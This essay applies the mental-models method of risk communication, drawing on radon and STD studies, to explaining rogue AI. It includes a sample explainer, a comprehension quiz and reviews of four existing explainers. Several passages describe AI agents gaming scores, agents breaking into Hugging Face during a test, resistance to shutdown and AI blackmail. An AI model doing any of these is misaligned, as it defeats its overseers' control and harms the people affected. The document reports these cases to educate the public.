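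1. Map what experts think matters. The writers draw a diagram with arrows showing what influences what. For radon, arrows run from the soil and the cracks in the floor to the amount of gas indoors, and from there to the chance of cancer. The map should cover whatever readers have to decide, such as whether to test their house.
2. Interview lay people openly. The interviewer begins with something like "Tell me about radon" and asks for more on whatever comes up. Specific questions come last, because they give away information.
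3. Compare the two. The writers look for things that people have wrong and for things they leave out. A survey then shows how common each gap is.
4. Write only what closes the gaps that matter. Another chapter of the book, *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, recommends choosing the facts that would affect the most people's decisions. There is little point in filling a common gap if doing so wouldn't change anyone's judgement.
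5. Test the draft on new readers. In the simplest test, people read it and say aloud whatever comes into their heads. A proper trial then compares it with another text.

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) reports that people in the radon interviews thought radon contaminated a house for years, like toxic waste. The experts hadn't expected this. A homeowner can usually fix the problem quite easily, but someone who thinks a bad result means a ruined house has a good reason not to test, and more statistics about cancer won't help.

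*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) gives another example of why the first question should be so vague. In the early 1990s, interviewers asked people just to tell them about climate change. People mentioned the ozone hole and aerosol cans but hardly ever energy use. If the interviewers had started by asking about power stations, they would have taught people the connection and never discovered that people weren't making it themselves.

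Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to find the most common beliefs, because new beliefs soon stop coming up. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against focus groups for this purpose, since people tend to keep quiet about beliefs the rest of the group doesn't share.

### How well the method works

One of the best tests of an explanation was about sexually transmitted disease. *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (Downs, Murray and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned 300 teenage girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content or ordinary brochures. Compared with the others, girls who watched the video were more likely to abstain from sex in the first three months and had fewer condom failures in the next three. After six months, they were also less likely to report that a doctor had diagnosed them with a sexually transmitted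 disease. Fewer of them tested positive for chlamydia in laboratory tests, but that difference could have been due to chance.

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of such studies, makes a stronger claim than the trial's own summary. It says clinical testing showed that the girls in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have a disease. It also says the video didn't teach the girls significantly more than the book and brochures did. Since the book had the same content as the video, the trial is better evidence for the video format than for the mental models method. *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes*, by Murray, Ashcraft and Downs, reports a later trial that was too small to detect a change in behaviour.

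The review found over 100 papers that used the method, but in only 12 had the researchers written a text and tested it, and only five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge. That is encouraging, but the researchers often wrote both the text and the test. If they write in a leaflet that radon leaves a house quickly and then test people on that fact, readers of that leaflet will naturally score higher than readers of one that covers something else.

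*Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three radon brochures using several kinds of test, including reading aloud, solving problems and judging statements as true or false. According to the review, the readers were students, who judged 58 statements and learned more from the brochures based on the method.

*Communicating radon risk effectively*, an earlier study for the US Environmental Protection Agency, shows why writers need to decide what counts as success, though it didn't use the mental models method. It compared five booklets and a one-page fact sheet by measuring how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their own home, and whether they felt they knew enough to decide about repairs. The fact sheet did poorly on all three measures, and no booklet was clearly best on all of them.

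### What a map of rogue AI would contain

An expert map for rogue AI could have six boxes:

- what training rewarded
- what the system learned to pursue
- how capable it is
- what people have let it reach
- how soon they notice a problem
- whether they can stop it at a bearable cost

Every box has an arrow leading to harm, directly or through another box. Consciousness, hatred and robot bodies don't need boxes.

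Readers' decisions are harder to identify for rogue AI than for radon, because rogue AI has no equivalent of a home test kit. But a reader may still have to decide whether to give an AI agent access to her email, whether to believe a headline, or which politician's plan makes sense. An explanation that helps with those decisions is useful even if the reader thinks extinction is very unlikely.

The method assumes that the expert map is more accurate than the public's, which is reasonable for radon. AI experts disagree much more than radon experts do. Field found that they fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee robot. A panel drawn from one group could present its opinion as fact. Recruiting from both would be better. The panelists could probably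 agree on the six boxes and argue about how strong the arrows are, and the explanation should then include that disagreement.

### Which gaps are real

Researchers have rarely compared expert and public views of AI in depth, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). The table compares five gaps that explainers commonly assume with the evidence from surveys and experiments.

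| Likely gap | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It must be conscious | In the experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, people who read that it acted by itself tended to assume it had feelings. Nobody asked whether it would need feelings to be dangerous. | Partly documented |
| It must hate us | In the survey by Nader and colleagues, most people who thought AI could take over the world didn't say it could feel emotion. | A guess, with some evidence against it |
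| It needs robots | Many people think of robots when they hear "AI". But only 0.6% of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction gave AI's lack of a body as a reason. | The image is documented, the belief is a guess |
| We can always unplug it | 35% of the experts in Field's survey agreed with this. Among the Americans who rejected the statement, 8.8% said people would stay in control, which is a broader claim. | Documented for some experts, a guess for the public |
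| Someone programmed it to do this | More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, but that could be a reasonable ranking of dangers. | A guess |

This list comes mostly from people who explain AI rather than from their audience, which is the weakness Morgan and colleagues complain about. It also leaves out the common objection that AI isn't a threat yet. That may be the most important gap if people take the objection to mean that nobody needs to prepare.

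A small research team could find out what people believe about rogue AI by interviewing fifteen of them. The interviewer would start with "Tell me what you've heard about AI getting out of control", then ask how that might happen and what people could do about it. She shouldn't mention robots, machines with feelings or pulling the plug before the interviewee does. She also shouldn't correct anybody, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say subject experts find especially hard. A survey could then count how many people share each belief.

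### A sample explanation

Until someone does those interviews, any explanation is a draft based partly on guesses. This one is for an adult with no technical background.

> (1) Some AI systems, called AI agents, now carry out whole jobs. A company can let one read its email, change its files and pay its bills, then leave it to work. (2) An agent's makers set it a huge number of exercises, and a computer adjusts it after each batch so that it scores a little better next time. It tends to learn whatever earns good scores, which may not be what its makers wanted. (3) An agent doesn't need feelings to cause trouble. A satnav keeps guiding you to an address after you miss a turning, without caring whether you arrive, and an agent can keep working towards a result in the same way. But engineers wrote the satnav's rules and can look up a mistake. Nobody writes an agent's behaviour line by line,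 so they usually can't do that with an agent. (4) In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could break into practice computers. Many agents had no honest way to pass. About 700 agents helped break into a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to find out how to cheat. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and its staff had seen agents break rules before. (5) Owners can usually switch an agent off. That helps less if they notice the problem late, if copies are running on other people's computers, or if a hospital can't work without the agent. An agent may also get around attempts to stop it, because it can't finish its job once it is off. (6) The worry is that future agents will be far more capable, that people will depend on them far more, and that one day people might be unable to correct or stop them. Nobody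 knows how likely that is. Some experts think it could well kill everyone, and others put the chance of that close to zero. (7) The best reason for doubt is that cheating on a test is a long way from causing a disaster. People own the computers, decide what agents can reach, and can fix faults as they find them. That may be enough, as long as they find the faults in time.

The reasons for these choices, paragraph by paragraph, are:

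1. The explanation begins with email, files and bills so that readers picture an office and not a robot. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* (2026) opens with the idea that "the robots are staging a rebellion". Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that people who repeatedly see false statements in a test may later remember them as true. The same may happen with myths in an article, though that is a guess.
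2. This paragraph is for readers who think somebody programmed the bad behaviour. It leaves out the words "training", "weights" and "misalignment", which a beginner doesn't need in order to follow the rest.
3. The first sentence deals with feelings directly, because the Corion experiments suggest that a plain statement works. The satnav is the only analogy, and stating its limit also reinforces the second paragraph.
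4. A real event is harder to dismiss than a prediction. The paragraph includes OpenAI's part in the attack, so that nobody comes away thinking the agents acted without human mistakes. "Apparently" is there because the motive is uncertain.
5. The paragraph starts by granting that the off switch usually works, since a reader who thinks so is mostly right. It then gives the exceptions. The hospital also hints at a gradual loss of control, which the explanation otherwise has no room for.
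6. There is no percentage, because estimates vary so widely that any single one would mislead. Readers may also understand a number differently from the person who wrote it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give the example of a "100-year flood", which people take to be more likely and more predictable than a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year.
7. Ending on the objection may make the explanation less persuasive, as it seemed to in the first round of the AI Impacts poll. But a reader who has never heard the objection doesn't fully understand the subject. The last sentence names the condition that the objection depends on, so sceptics and worriers can see what they disagree about.

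The explanation has no separate sentence about hatred because the evidence that people think AI must hate them is weak, and the satnav and cheating-agent examples both show behaviour without hatred. If interviews found that the belief was common, the explanation would need a sentence to address it.

The sample's wording is fairly easy. Adults in the United States read on average at a seventh- to ninth-grade level, according to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, who recommend the Flesch–Kincaid formula for estimating the school grade a reader needs. The sample has about 13.3 words per sentence and 1.40 syllables per word, so its grade is 0.39 × 13.3 + 11.8 × 1.40 − 15.59, or about 6. But the formula can't detect a familiar word that readers take in the wrong sense. "Agent" might make someone think of a spy or an estate agent, and only reading the sample aloud with real people would reveal that.

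### Six questions that a sceptic can get right

Questions about risk, confidence and priorities, like those Kestin and Soares asked at Harvard, can't show whether anyone could explain the argument. A test of understanding should use new cases, so that readers can't just repeat the text, and a well-informed sceptic should be able to get full marks.

| Question | A right answer | A telling wrong answer |
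|---|---|---|
| 1. A delivery firm scores its agent on how few customers report missing parcels. Reports fall to zero. Are the parcels arriving? | Maybe not. The agent may have made it harder to report them. | "Yes, it did what they asked." This person takes a good score for the result it was meant to measure. |
| 2. Scientists prove that an agent feels nothing. Does that make it safe to run a power station? | No. It could still work towards the wrong result. | "Yes, it has no reason to hurt anyone." This person thinks harm needs a feeling behind it. |
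| 3. An agent can only send messages and pay bills. How could it injure somebody? | It could, for example, cancel the repair of a dangerous boiler. | "It would have to control a robot first." This person forgets that people act on messages. |
| 4. An agent keeps breaking a rule. Can its makers find the line of code that tells it to and delete it? | Probably not. The behaviour came from training. | "Yes, somebody must have put it there." This person thinks of an agent as ordinary software. |
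| 5. When would switching off a bank's agent solve the problem, and when wouldn't it? | It would if staff notice early and can do the work themselves. It wouldn't undo a year of bad payments. | "Always, it needs electricity" or "Never, it would stop us". Both people have missed that it depends on the situation. |
| 6. Anna accepts everything in the explanation but thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Has she misunderstood it? | No. She may expect people to find and fix faults in time. | "Yes, or she'd be terrified." This person confuses understanding with agreement. |

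The fifth question is useful because "always" and "never" are both wrong answers, so it can reveal an explanation that has only replaced one false belief with the other.

Readers could also say how sure they are of each answer. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend this because a confident mistake needs correcting and a right answer that someone only half believes needs support. At the end, readers could separately estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The explanation has worked if comprehension scores go up and estimates of the risk don't, but if only the estimates go up, it has persuaded people without explaining anything.

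A fair trial would randomly give half the participants this explanation and the other half a news article of similar length about the same incident. Somebody other than the writer should set the questions, to avoid the problem the review found. If 40% of people who read the article and 60% of those who read the explanation would get a question right, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need just under 100 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The reading-aloud stage should come first and needs only a handful of people.

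### Four existing explainers

People who want an explanation today can choose from several kinds, and their makers want different things.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote *How to discuss AI Risks* for people who want to talk to others about the risk. The guide encourages them to mention that the public can write to elected representatives and vote on the issue. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to support an international halt to building superintelligence. In *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a 2017 video from the computer science YouTube channel Computerphile, AI safety researcher Rob Miles explains why a robot might resist being turned off. He mostly wants viewers to see why the problem is hard. The September 2026 article in The Korea Times on whether AI could escape human control is meant to inform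 readers and contains no call to action.

The table shows how well each one closes the five gaps. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested all four on readers.

| Explainer | Must be conscious | Must hate us | Needs robots | Can always unplug it | Someone programmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's guide | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
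| Computerphile's video | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| The Korea Times' article | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The guide's two-sentence version of the argument is that AI may soon be much more powerful than people, and that there is a good chance people won't be able to control it. A listener could agree with both sentences and still not know why control would fail. The four-sentence pitch in *KISS AI Safety* has the same problem. The guide does mention fraud and AI systems that blackmailed people despite their safety training, so a listener would at least hear about harm that doesn't involve robots and behaviour that the makers had tried to prevent.

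The guide's advice on conversation is better. It recommends plain words, real incidents and honesty about uncertainty. It also tells speakers to listen first, since someone who says she worries about losing her job may be worried about losing control of her life. This is similar to the interview step of the mental models method, but the guide treats people's concerns as openings for the speaker's own view, whereas an interviewer might learn from them that the message needs to change.

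The book covers the most, as expected given its length. But its title states its most extreme conclusion, and readers who reject that may never reach the useful chapters. Campaigners wrote the book, so readers who want the strongest objections will have to look elsewhere.

Of the four, the video best explains why a machine might resist a stop button without hatred. But its example is a robot making tea, which reinforces the idea that AI needs a body. Miles also describes a designer giving the robot its goal, as people often did before today's language models, so viewers may conclude that the designer only has to write a better goal. The example also doesn't show why a hospital might hesitate to press a stop button that works, since the robot won't let anyone near its button.

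The Korea Times is the most balanced. It says "No one knows" how reasonable the fears are, and notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails before the July incidents. It also lists ways AI could cause disaster without robots, such as manipulating governments into a conflict or disrupting food and energy networks. But it doesn't explain why the models "succeeded in acting on their own", so a reader could easily think they had become conscious. Two sentences would fix most of this: "Nobody programmed the agents to do this. They had learned in training to keep looking for ways to get a good score, which doesn't require feelings."
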